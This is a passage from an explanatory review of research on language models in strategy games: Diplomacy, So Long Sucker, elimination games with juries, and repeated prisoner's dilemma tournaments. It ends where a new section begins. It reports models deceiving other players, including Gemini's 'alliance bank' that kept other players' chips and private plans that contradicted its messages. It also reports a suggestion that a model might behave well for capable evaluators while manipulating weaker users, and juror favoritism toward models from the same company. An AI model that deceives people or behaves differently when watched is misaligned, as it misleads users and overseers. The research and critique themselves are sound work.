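There is little published evidence on newer models. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, an online ranking of 15 models, puts Gemini 3 Pro first at 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. The ranking omits details of the opponents, the countries and the number of games. It measures only success, so it cannot show whether Opus 4.5 is as peaceable as Every found earlier Claude models to be. The leading models have also changed again since.

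Changing the country a model plays is fairly easy. *Richelieu* (2024), which tested a Diplomacy system built on language models, assigned the system a random country in each game. Over many games, this keeps a good or bad country from distorting the average. To find out whether a model's character changes with its country, as Every noticed with R1, researchers would also need to report promises and attacks separately for each country.

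Duffy and colleagues say future work could cover all seven countries and use more varied opponents. Their 20 games as France cost between $15 and $250 per model. At the same prices, 20 games as each country would cost roughly $100 to $1,750 per model.

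## Elimination games among language models

A Diplomacy player can stay loyal to an ally for a whole game and share a draw. Elimination games with a single survivor don't allow this, so an alliance between two players who both want to win must end at some point. The risk of turning on an ally depends on how the rules remove players. In the board game So Long Sucker, players go out when they run out of chips, and an ally who has gone out can no longer retaliate. In other games, the players vote one another out, and the eliminated players choose the winner.

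### A game in which no alliance can last

Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented So Long Sucker in 1950. Each of the four players starts with chips of their own color, seven in Nash's version. De Carufel and Jerade explain that on each turn, a player puts a chip on an empty pile or on top of an existing one, then usually chooses who moves next. When a chip lands on another of the same color, the player of that color captures the pile, discards at least one chip from it and moves next. A player who has no chips left when their turn comes is out unless someone donates one.

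A player can guarantee a capture only by making a deal. Suppose it is Yellow's turn and Yellow is low on chips. Red asks Yellow to play a blue chip on an empty pile and pass the turn to Red. In return, Red promises to capture another pile and give Yellow the yellow chip in it. Once Red has the pile, nothing forces Red to keep the promise.

In January 2026 a developer who posts on the forum LessWrong as fernando yt had four language models play the game. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. They made 15,736 decisions in 162 games, 16 of which were mirror matches between four copies of Gemini. The developer's article, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), says that winning requires betrayal.

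Every alliance in this game has to end, but players can end one without breaking a promise. Many deals cover only one or two piles, so Red could, for example, return a yellow chip as agreed and attack Yellow on the next turn. A LessWrong commenter on the study pointed out that players could even announce the odds that they would turn on a partner. An evaluator measuring honesty in this game should therefore count broken promises rather than ended alliances.

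### Longer games, different winners

The developer varied one rule, the number of chips each player started with. Games with three chips averaged about 17 turns, and games with seven averaged about 55. According to the original article, going from three chips to seven cut GPT-OSS's share of wins from 67% to 10% and raised Gemini's from 9% to 90%. A later page by the developer, *SLS-Bench v1*, gives different figures for the long games and the number of games behind each result.

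| Model | 3 chips (43 games) | 5 chips (20 games) | 7 chips (10 games) | 7 chips, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0% |

The reversal, the most striking result, is probably real even though only ten games support it. Chance would produce a fall as large as GPT-OSS's, from 29 wins in 43 games to 2 in 10, only about 1% of the time. But ten games are far too few to measure how large the reversal is, and the revision from 90% to 70% is a difference of only two games. The published counts are also hard to reconcile, since the games in the table add up to 73, exactly half of the 146 that the developer reports between different models.

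The win rates don't establish the developer's conclusion that Gemini's manipulation helps it win over many turns and that short tests therefore underestimate how well a model can deceive. Remembering the position and planning ahead also help a player win a longer game, and Gemini may have been better at both. Playing the same games without messages would help separate the two explanations. The next version of the benchmark will score games with and without messages separately.

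### The alliance bank

The developer's main evidence of deception comes from the messages. Gemini offered to hold other players' chips "for safekeeping," called the arrangement an "alliance bank," and promised to return the chips later. When it no longer needed its partners, it announced that the bank was closed and kept the chips.

Models could also write private notes with an optional thinking tool. In one note, Gemini planned to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, while it told Yellow that they could both win by working together. The developer found 107 such contradictions between a model's notes and its messages. These are better evidence of intent than broken promises alone, because a model can break a promise by mistake. But they don't show that Gemini would deceive anyone in a game that didn't reward deception.

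GPT-OSS never used the tool, and the developer inferred that it had no private view of the truth and was just producing plausible talk. But a reader on Hacker News, where the developer posts as lout332, noted that the tool was separate from the models' own reasoning. A model can plan in its ordinary reasoning without using an optional tool, so the lack of tool use is weak evidence of what GPT-OSS knew.

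The developer also counted 237 "gaslighting" phrases from Gemini: "look at the board" (89 times), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). A player could use any of these phrases while telling the truth. One LessWrong reader who played against Kimi K2 found that it kept making mistakes about who had which chips and claimed that players had been eliminated when everyone was still in. The developer agreed that Kimi K2 had trouble following the game. Gemini may therefore have been right when it accused some opponents of hallucinating.

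### Does Gemini exploit the weak and cooperate with equals?

Gemini's messages changed greatly when it played against copies of itself.

| | Gemini against other models | Four copies of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of an "alliance bank" | 23 | 0 |
| Mentions of "rotation" | 12 | 377 |
| "Gaslighting" phrases | 237 | About 0 |
| Share of wins | 70% for Gemini in long games | About 25% for each copy |

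The copies of Gemini proposed taking turns fairly, and one said that five piles were down and they were all still friends. The developer concluded that Gemini exploits weak opponents and cooperates with those it expects to reciprocate, and warned that a model might therefore behave well when capable evaluators test it and then manipulate less capable users.

The even share of wins does not support this reading. Each game has one winner, so four copies will each win 25% of games on average, whether they cooperate or constantly cheat one another. Similar results for the four colors would show only that no seat had a large advantage.

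The change in language is better evidence. Mentions of rotation rose from 12 in up to 146 games to 377 in 16, too large an increase to be chance. Some of it may be repetition, since a mirror match has four copies of Gemini talking instead of one, and each may pick up phrases from the others. The disappearance of the bank is weaker evidence, because one scheme can produce several mentions and the original 23 may have come from only a handful of games. The counts also don't show what the copies did. One copy still won each mirror match, so the rotation must have ended with the other three out of the game, but we can't tell from the counts whether the winner broke a promise.

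Even if Gemini's conduct changed as much as its language, the cause would be unclear because the opponents differed in several ways at once. The copies were more skilled than Kimi K2 or Qwen3, and they shared Gemini's style, habits and probably its ideas about what made a good opening offer. A bank requires somebody willing to deposit chips, and a rotation requires partners who can keep track of whose turn it is. A player that always made the offer most likely to succeed, as it saw things, might therefore propose a bank to confused opponents and a rotation to competent ones. Its disposition would be conditional, but not because it was kinder to equals, and many other players might do the same in Gemini's place. Mirror matches for the other three models would have shown whether they too become more cooperative among copies.

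Games against people give some evidence against the developer's reading. After the first study, the developer put the game online, and 605 people each completed a game against three AI players. A later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that people won 88.4% of these games, compared with the 25% expected if all four players had been equally good. If Gemini were honest with opponents at least as skilled as itself, the suspicious phrases should have disappeared here as well. Gemini used 544 of them, more than any other model, although it mentioned an alliance bank only seven times. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Gemini may have aimed many of the phrases at the other AI players.

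The human win rate is uncertain because only about one in ten of the games people opened was finished. The developer argues that losing was not why people quit, since the human player had been eliminated in only 0.7% of the abandoned games. But in 98% of those games nobody had been eliminated, so the figures don't show who was ahead. The software also had faults, including one that left an early player stuck at a request for a donation, which the developer then fixed.

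In the same data, unequal numbers of games can look like a difference between models. When people captured a pile and chose whose chip to destroy, they chose one of Kimi K2's 51% of the time. Kimi K2 filled at least 942 of the 1,815 AI seats, or 52%, so people chose its chips about as often as they would have by picking AI opponents at random. The developer, however, called the 51% disproportionate and concluded that models which attract attention get eliminated.

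In the planned second version of the benchmark, each model will play against the same three opponents: Kimi K2, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. This will make different models' results comparable, but it can't test whether Gemini treats equals differently, because Gemini already beats all three in long games. To test that, the developer would need opponents from other companies that match Gemini's skill, and ideally also weaker opponents that write like Gemini. If Gemini proposed rotation to the equally skilled opponents and a bank to the weaker ones, the difference in skill would be the likelier cause. The reverse would suggest that Gemini was responding to its opponents' style or identity.

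### Games with a jury

In So Long Sucker, a betrayed ally can do no more harm once it is eliminated, but in two other games for language models, the eliminated players choose the winner. In Lech Mazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark*, eight models talk in public and in private before each secret vote. The last two make closing statements to a jury of the six eliminated players. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) uses a similar format inspired by the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under random names and don't know which model is behind each name. In each of five rounds, they hold private conversations, make speeches and vote someone out. The five eliminated players then choose between the two finalists.

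| | Elimination Game | Agent Island |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 8 | 7 |
| Eliminations before the final | 6 | 5 |
| Private conversations | In pairs, based on the players' ranked preferences | Each player picks one partner per round |
| Jurors | 6 | 5 |
| What the rating uses | Every player's final place | Only who won |

The difference in the last row affects what a high rating means. Mazur's points fit a scale that gives 1 for first place, 6/7 for second, and so on down to 0 for eighth. On that scale, a finalist gets at least 6/7 of a point, and winning the jury vote adds only 1/7. In Agent Island, a finalist who loses gets no more credit than the first player eliminated. A model that survives every vote but alienates the jurors could therefore do well in the Elimination Game and badly in Agent Island.

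### What a betrayal costs

A jury gives players a reason to be loyal, or at least to seem loyal. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol remain in Agent Island. Alice has promised Bob a place in the final. Bob is popular, so each of the five jurors would choose Alice over him with a probability of only 40%. Against Carol, Alice's chance with each juror would be 60%. If Carol is going to vote against Bob, Alice's vote decides which of them goes out. She needs three of the five jurors to win. (These probabilities are invented, and the calculation treats the jurors' votes as independent.)

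| What Alice does | How the jurors react | Alice's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her promise and faces Bob | | 32% |
| Votes Bob out and faces Carol | Nobody minds | 68% |
| Votes Bob out and faces Carol | Bob votes against her | 48% |
| Votes Bob out and faces Carol | Bob votes against her, and her chance with each other juror falls to 50% | 31% |

Keeping her promise is worthwhile for Alice only if the other jurors, and not just Bob, would hold a betrayal against her, and even then the advantage is slight. Loyalty in such a game is therefore weak evidence of a loyal disposition, because a player that cares only about winning may also keep its word when the jury can see what it does.

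Secret votes make betrayal less risky. Players in Agent Island learn who was eliminated but not how each player voted, so Alice could betray someone early and deny it. The secrecy fails when only three players are left. If Bob votes against Carol and is eliminated anyway, he can work out that Alice voted against him, because Carol would have been eliminated if Alice had voted against her.

The table also shows why strong players become targets. Each finalist would rather face someone the jury dislikes, so a persuasive ally grows more dangerous as the final approaches. In Mazur's published extracts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to drop its closest ally because it was "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds," and DeepSeek R1 wanted to remove a player because "P2's jury appeal outweighs ours." These decisions resemble those in a three-way duel, where the weaker shooters aim at the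 strongest one without needing to dislike them.

R1's tone also changed with its audience. In a private message it advised an ally to keep another player "trusting until we pivot," while in an appeal to jurors it asked for a victory that would "reflect respect, not ruthlessness." Mazur chose these extracts because they were entertaining, so they show that models reason this way but not how often they do.

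Whether juries punish betrayal is less clear. Murphy expects aggressive players to lose jurors' support but did not measure whether they do across the 999 games. The one game that Murphy prints at length gives mixed evidence. The finalists, XTFR and PXBB, both told the jurors exactly whom they had voted against. XTFR had voted at least once against four of the five jurors, and PXBB against three. XTFR also presented its vote against a close ally as proof that it put its rules before loyalty. PXBB won, although it had voted against another player, QSZX, in a round when QSZX believed the two had agreed to spare each other.

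One game can't show why jurors voted as they did, but Murphy has published the logs of all 999 games. A researcher could use them to compare how often jurors support finalists who voted to remove them with how often they support finalists who didn't. Separating removal votes the juror knew about from secret ones would help, because only known votes can provoke revenge, while both kinds may reflect earlier disagreements or a finalist's judgment that the juror was a threat.

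Mazur's project measures how often a model betrays players it has talked to in private. This rate is hard to interpret as a trait of the model. Each round has three private conversations, so a player who lasts until only three remain has probably talked to both of the others and must still vote against one. If such votes count as betrayals, surviving longer will raise a model's rate even if it never breaks a promise. A fairer measure would compare models at the same stage of the game and count only votes against players the model had promised to spare.

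### Ratings and results

Murphy rates the models with the Plackett–Luce method. Each model *i* has a skill, *λᵢ*, and its chance of winning a game is its share of the total skill of the seven players:

*chance that i wins = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇)*

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares the method to drawing balls from an urn. A model with twice the skill of another is twice as likely to come out first. Drawing again without the first model gives second place, and so on. The method extends the one behind Elo, the rating system best known from chess, to more than two players. Murphy needs only the first draw, because Agent Island rewards only the winner.

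A model with a skill of 5.64 would win 5.64 ÷ 11.64 = 48% of its games against six opponents with a skill of 1. If a model with a skill of 3.10 replaced one of those opponents, the first model's chance of winning would fall to 5.64 ÷ 13.74 = 41%. Murphy starts every model's estimated skill around 1 and adjusts it for the model's results. Winning against strong opponents raises the estimate more than winning against weak ones.

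GPT-5.5 was clearly the best of the 49 models in May 2026. An even share of wins would be one in seven, or 14%.

| Model | Skill | 95% interval | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 | 152 | 68 (45%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 | 249 | 77 (31%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 | 246 | 69 (28%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.52 | 1.69–3.60 | 254 | 68 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38–3.05 | 268 | 58 (22%) |
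| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.88 | 1.25–2.78 | 270 | 56 (21%) |
| o3 | 1.50 | 0.71–2.69 | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.13 | 0.72–1.72 | 275 | 37 (13%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.44 | 0.13–0.96 | 55 | 4 (7%) |

The table leaves out some lower-ranked models and GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seventh after only five games. Ratings are adjusted for opponents, which is why o3 has a lower rating than Claude Opus 4.6 even though it won more often. Gemini 3 Flash won 7 of 10 long games of So Long Sucker but only 4 of 55 here, where the rules were different and the opponents were much stronger. Its earlier success is therefore weak evidence of how well it manipulates capable players.

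Being a target evidently didn't stop GPT-5.5 from winning more than three times its even share of games. In the three-way duel, everyone knows who shoots best, but players in Agent Island have to judge one another's skill from conversation, and a skilled player may be able to hide that skill. Murphy could test this by revealing the models' names in some games. If GPT-5.5 were then eliminated earlier despite playing the same way, its reputation would be the likely reason.

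Mazur's early 2025 leaderboard for the Elimination Game ranked GPT-4.5 Preview first of 24 models with a rating of 6.68, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking at 6.66 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 6.32. The ratings come from TrueSkill, which also estimates the uncertainty of each rating. That uncertainty was about 0.3 for each of the top two models, so the data don't show which was better. According to SourcePulse's *elimination_game* page, Mazur was still updating the project about ten months after creating it, so this leaderboard is probably out of date.

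Like the online Diplomacy ranking, these ratings measure success, not character. Plackett–Luce also assumes that the ratio between two models' chances of winning stays the same no matter who else is playing. That assumption can fail if some jurors favor one of the finalists for reasons of their own, and Murphy found signs that they do.

### Jurors and their companies

Jurors are kingmakers, and Agent Island gives them nothing for choosing one finalist over the other, so their votes are payoff-neutral under its rules.

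Murphy tested whether models favor finalists from the same company, using only finals between models from different companies. The analysis contains 3,601 pairs of a juror and a finalist, and fits this equation:

*vote = popularity of the finalist's company + β × same company + error*

Here *vote* is 1 if the juror chose the finalist and 0 otherwise, and *same company* is 1 if the two models come from the same developer. The popularity term keeps votes for good finalists from being mistaken for same-company preference. For example, if OpenAI's models win votes from everyone, that raises OpenAI's popularity rather than β.

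The estimate for β was 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 11.8. Murphy also estimated it separately by company.

| Finalist's company | Extra support from the same company's models | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 points | below 0.001 |
| Google | +10.4 points | 0.127 |
| xAI | +7.5 points | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | +3.7 points | 0.178 |

Only OpenAI's estimate is clearly different from zero. Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI, but the estimates for Google and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from Anthropic's. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is better supported, since a rough calculation from the p-values suggests that chance would produce one that large less than 3% of the time.

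The effect is big enough to change some results. Suppose one of the five jurors comes from OpenAI and the other four are equally likely to choose either finalist. If the OpenAI juror's chance of choosing the OpenAI finalist rises from 50% to 65.7%, that finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 56%. The true preference may be somewhat smaller, because Murphy's comparison group includes jurors from the other finalist's company, who may be favoring their own company's finalist.

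This is better evidence of a disposition than most conduct in elimination games, since it appears across many games and the rules don't reward it. The kind of disposition it might be is much less certain. The players had random names, so the names didn't show an OpenAI juror which finalist came from OpenAI. The juror may have recognized a familiar way of writing, or it may have preferred arguments like its own without identifying their source. For example, the jurors in the printed game had spent several rounds debating which standards a good player should meet, and models with similar training may agree on such standards.

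Gratitude could produce the same figures. Two models from one company may form an alliance more easily early in the game, and the one that is eliminated may then reward its former partner with its jury vote. Researchers can check this in the published logs by comparing jurors who had the same history with a finalist, including private conversations, promises and votes. If the preference disappeared in that comparison, it would come from the alliances rather than the final vote.

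Replaying only the final vote would separate the other explanations. A researcher could give the same two speeches to new jurors who had not played the game, which would remove gratitude and revenge. Another model could then rewrite both speeches in one style while keeping their arguments. If OpenAI's models still preferred the OpenAI finalist, they would be responding to the arguments rather than the style. The researcher could also label the speeches with company names, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Jurors that followed the label even when it was false would be showing loyalty to a company, which the anonymous games cannot reveal.

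The size of the preference in other settings is also unknown. Murphy notes that the models received no explicit reward for winning and might act differently if more were at stake.

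## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with a changing chance of ending

In an elimination game, alliances, votes and speeches all affect the result, so it is hard to change one incentive without changing others. The prisoner's dilemma has only two players and two moves. When the same pair plays it repeatedly, a researcher can change how much the future matters by changing only the chance that the game ends after each round.

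Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the points a player gets.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point, while each gets 3 if both cooperate.

### When cooperation pays

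If there may be another round, the partner may get a chance to respond. Suppose the partner cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game, a strategy called grim trigger. Let *c* be the chance of another round. A player who always cooperates can expect this many points:

*3 + 3c + 3c² + … = 3 / (1 − c)*

A player who defects from the start gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round:

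*5 + c + c² + … = 5 + c / (1 − c)*

Cooperation is at least as good when *3 ≥ 5(1 − c) + c*, which simplifies to:

*c ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2*

The top of the fraction is what a player gains by defecting once, and the bottom is the gap between the best payoff and the punishment payoff. The *termination probability*, the chance that the game ends after any given round, is *1 − c*.

| Termination probability | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
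|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

A player has more reason to exploit a more forgiving partner. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so a player can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and return to cooperation. That earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3, which is worthwhile if *c* is below two-thirds. Termination probabilities of 10% and 25% still favor cooperation because they make *c* 0.9 and 0.75. Defecting is best against a partner who always defects, however long the game lasts.

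### The 2025 tournaments

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments with these payoffs, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Six had 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. The classic strategies included tit for tat, grim trigger and a player that moved at random. Four tournaments combined older or newer models with a termination probability of 10% or 25%. Another used the newer models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 75%.

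Each tournament had five phases, in which every player met every other. After each phase, the more successful strategies gained copies according to this rule:

*new copies = old copies × (strategy's average score per move / average for all strategies)²*

The results were then rounded and the total restored to 24. Squaring increases the effect of small advantages. A strategy with two copies would get 2 × 1.44 = 2.88 copies, rounded to three, if it scored 20% above average, and 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 copies, rounded to one, if it scored 20% below.

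Survival therefore depended on relative payoff, but the models' instructions were to maximize their own total score. As Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it, the prompt included the payoffs, the termination probability and the history of the match, but not the selection rule. So a model's elimination is poor evidence that it misunderstood its goal.

Rounding also affected the results. When the newer models played with a 25% termination probability, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase, and Payne and Alloui-Cros call this probability an equilibrium "sweet spot." But a strategy with two copies keeps both unless it scores about 12% above or 13% below average, so moderate differences in success would not have changed the number of copies.

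### Strategic fingerprints

A *strategic fingerprint* is how often a player cooperates after each possible result of the previous round. The table gives the newer models' fingerprints and overall cooperation rates.

| How often the model cooperated | GPT-4o mini, 10% | 25% | 75% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% |
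| After both cooperated | 99.2% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0% |
| After only the partner defected | 15.5% | 18.5% | 16.7% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0% |
| After only the model defected | 33.3% | 55.9% | – | 20.2% | 12.8% | 0% |
| After both defected | 8.9% | 16.0% | – | 8.3% | 12.2% | 0% |

When the chance of ending was 10% or 25%, both models almost always kept cooperating after they and their partner had both cooperated. At 75%, Gemini defected nearly every time and grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase.

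The fingerprints at 75% are based on few decisions, because they leave out opening moves and most matches lasted only one round. Gemini made nearly 1,400 decisions in that tournament, and only about 30 were cooperative, all of them opening moves. Roughly a quarter of the matches it opened by cooperating would have continued past the first round, so its 0% cooperation rate after mutual cooperation probably comes from fewer than ten cases. The overall cooperation rates are much stronger evidence, since chance could not produce a gap between 2% and 96% over so many decisions.

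GPT-4o mini seems to have followed much the same conditional strategy at every termination probability, although Payne and Alloui-Cros say that its strategy collapsed at 75% into "pure, unconditional cooperation." At 75%, when a partner had exploited it and the match continued, it retaliated five times out of six, about as often as in the longer games. Its overall cooperation rate may have risen only because short matches gave it fewer defections to answer.

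### Following incentives, being kind or missing the point

Any player trying to maximize its score under these payoffs would switch at 75% as Gemini did, so the switch is little evidence about Gemini's values. The press nevertheless treated it as a character trait, as in 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*. The models changed their play between tournaments with different chances of ending. Within a tournament, that chance was the same after every round, so the article is wrong to describe Gemini defecting more as the final round approached.

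A difference in disposition is more likely to show in the longer games. When the chance of ending was 10%, GPT-4o mini and Gemini averaged 2.80 and 2.79 points per move, although after being exploited, GPT-4o mini cooperated more than four times as often as Gemini. The rules apparently gave neither style much advantage, so they don't explain why the models differed.

GPT-4o mini's cooperation at a 75% chance of ending went against both the payoffs and its instructions. It could reflect a cooperative disposition, or the model could have failed to work out what that chance implied. The models' written reasons offer some evidence. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of them. At 75%, Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in 146 of the 148 cases where the classifiers agreed, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-4o mini.

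In one of its reasons, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance of ending, then chose to cooperate because this "could foster trust" and lead to more cooperative rounds. It had also written that cooperation tends to produce a higher total score over several rounds. Both arguments treat cooperation as a way to earn points, which fits a miscalculation or a habit better than a willingness to sacrifice points for a partner. However, ten classified reasons are too few to establish which explanation is correct.

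Among Gemini's decisions whose classified reasons mentioned the length of the game, only one was to cooperate, and it came from an arithmetic error. Gemini calculated that a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1.33. Cooperation would have been sensible if the average had been four.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the written reasons are part of how the models decide, since the models write them before choosing a move. That order makes it plausible that the reasons affect the choice, but a model could also write a justification for a choice it was already likely to make. A researcher could test this by correcting Gemini's calculation from four rounds to 1.33 and letting it continue. If it then defected, the written calculation would have affected its choice.

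The game's fame is another complication, because these models were probably trained on many accounts of how tit for tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Gemini even named the strategy in its mistaken argument for cooperating. A model might cooperate because those accounts recommend it, without considering the termination probability. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that the two models were probably trained on the same literature but played differently. This shows that they did not simply follow the same learned strategy, but each could have learned a different one.

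They also ran each condition only once. Another run could easily change the smaller differences, such as GPT-4o mini's rise from 33% to 56% after it had exploited a partner. They tested only three termination probabilities, too few to show where Gemini's behavior changes. Testing values between 25% and 75% would show whether it changes near the point where the payoffs begin to favor a different strategy.

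### The same model against different opponents

The last tournament had 20 players: four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the random player and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. Each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, cooperating 63% of the time after a partner had exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini.

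GPT-4o mini's figure was only 15.5% in the earlier tournament with the same payoffs and termination probability but different opponents. A fingerprint accounts for only the previous round, although the models could see up to 20 previous moves. A model may forgive a partner that has defected once but not one that has defected ten times. The 47% figure therefore partly reflects GPT-4o mini's opponents. The ranking is more informative because all three models played in the same population, although their histories with it could still have differed.

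### Newer models and the chance of another round

The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* noted that all the models in these tournaments were small and some were already old. Studies with other models differ on how much the chance of another round matters.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six models with people who had played under the same rules. With the payoffs it used, the threshold for *c* was (100 − 65) / (100 − 35), or about 54%.

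| Chance of another round | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 33% | 100% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 27% | 38% | 100% | 48% | 9% |
| 75% | 38% | 38% | 99% | 37% | 4% |

People cooperated more as the chance of another round rose, but the models' average cooperation rate barely changed. o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, almost always defected. This may be reasonable even when the chance of another round is 75%, because a player who expects its partner to defect should defect too.

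Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looks like a committed cooperator in the table, cooperated only 37.5% of the time when the prompt said that the game would last exactly one round instead of giving a 0% chance of another. The two games are identical, so neither the incentives nor a fixed concern for the partner can explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models respond to any mention of future rounds, even when the chance of one is zero. The one-round figures appear to rest on only 32 decisions per model, but the difference between 12 cooperative choices and 32 is large.

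More recent models responded clearly to repetition. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize their own points in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma whose threshold is also one-half. When the games were played once, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Cooperation became much more common when there was an 80% chance of another round. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing that chance to 70% or 90% made no noticeable difference, but all three values are above the threshold, so the basic incentive was the same.

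*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested a wider range in a game where players decide whether to give up points to help one another. It varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99. This factor reduces the value of later points, much as a chance of ending does. Most models cooperated more as the factor rose, especially reasoning models.

To interpret such results, an observer needs to know what the models knew about when the game would end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) includes a correction on this point. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts gave only the current round number, so the models could not know which round would be the last. Their cooperation, which stayed around 90% to the end, could therefore have been a sensible strategy.

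### Does a company's style persist?

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe a fingerprint for each company, but a company's later models can play very differently from its earlier ones. In *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025), Meta's Llama 2 was more forgiving than people, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found larger changes among 25 models. Across ten cooperation games, the cooperation rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In these games, the contrast between cooperative OpenAI models and ruthless Google models had reversed.

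The decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models did not extend to all the newer ones, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. But its results aren't directly comparable with those of the small models, because GPT-5.4 and the other larger models played only against fixed strategies, while the small ones also played one another. Affonso's comparison of Anthropic's models has the same problem. The small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and the four larger models 69% to 72%.

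Most of these games lasted ten rounds, and the models had this information. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a player who wants only points should defect in it.

| Model | Cooperation after partner cooperated | Cooperation after partner defected | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

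Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and then never in the tenth, as a player following the incentives would. Google's models also remained unforgiving, so that part of the 2025 fingerprint seems to have lasted. Claude became less forgiving. Claude 3 Haiku had cooperated 63% of the time after a partner exploited it, while Opus 4.6 seldom cooperated after a defection, though it faced different opponents.

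Opus 4.6's cooperation in the last round is better evidence of a disposition than GPT-4o mini's at 75%, because Opus only had to recognize that no round would follow. Affonso cautions that it may not have applied this reasoning. Instructions may also matter. The sample prompt Affonso prints gives the rules and the history but no goal, so a model could choose its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also among Affonso's most cooperative models, yet it defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single games, where the prompt told it to maximize its points. It may cooperate by default but follow a goal when given one, though the games also differed in length.

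In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found more continuity by asking models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then competed in simulated populations. With the standard prompt, aggressive strategies took over the population 2% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4% for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 14% for GPT-4o. It also differed between two Google models, at 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the company that made a model does not reliably predict its rate.

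These figures are weaker evidence about disposition than choices made during play. The researcher asked for aggressive strategies, so their success partly reflects how well a model writes them. Each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, and Zúñiga Bolívar notes that differences in coding ability could look like differences between companies.

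## Changing payoffs, personas and wording one at a time

Studies of the prisoner's dilemma are hard to compare because they use different models, payoffs and prompts. A researcher who changes only one of these can see how much it matters. Four recent experiments tried to do this, though not all of them managed to change only one thing. They varied the size of the payoffs, the character a model plays, what it knows about its opponent, and the goals of agents whose prompts never mention strategy.

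### The same game with bigger numbers

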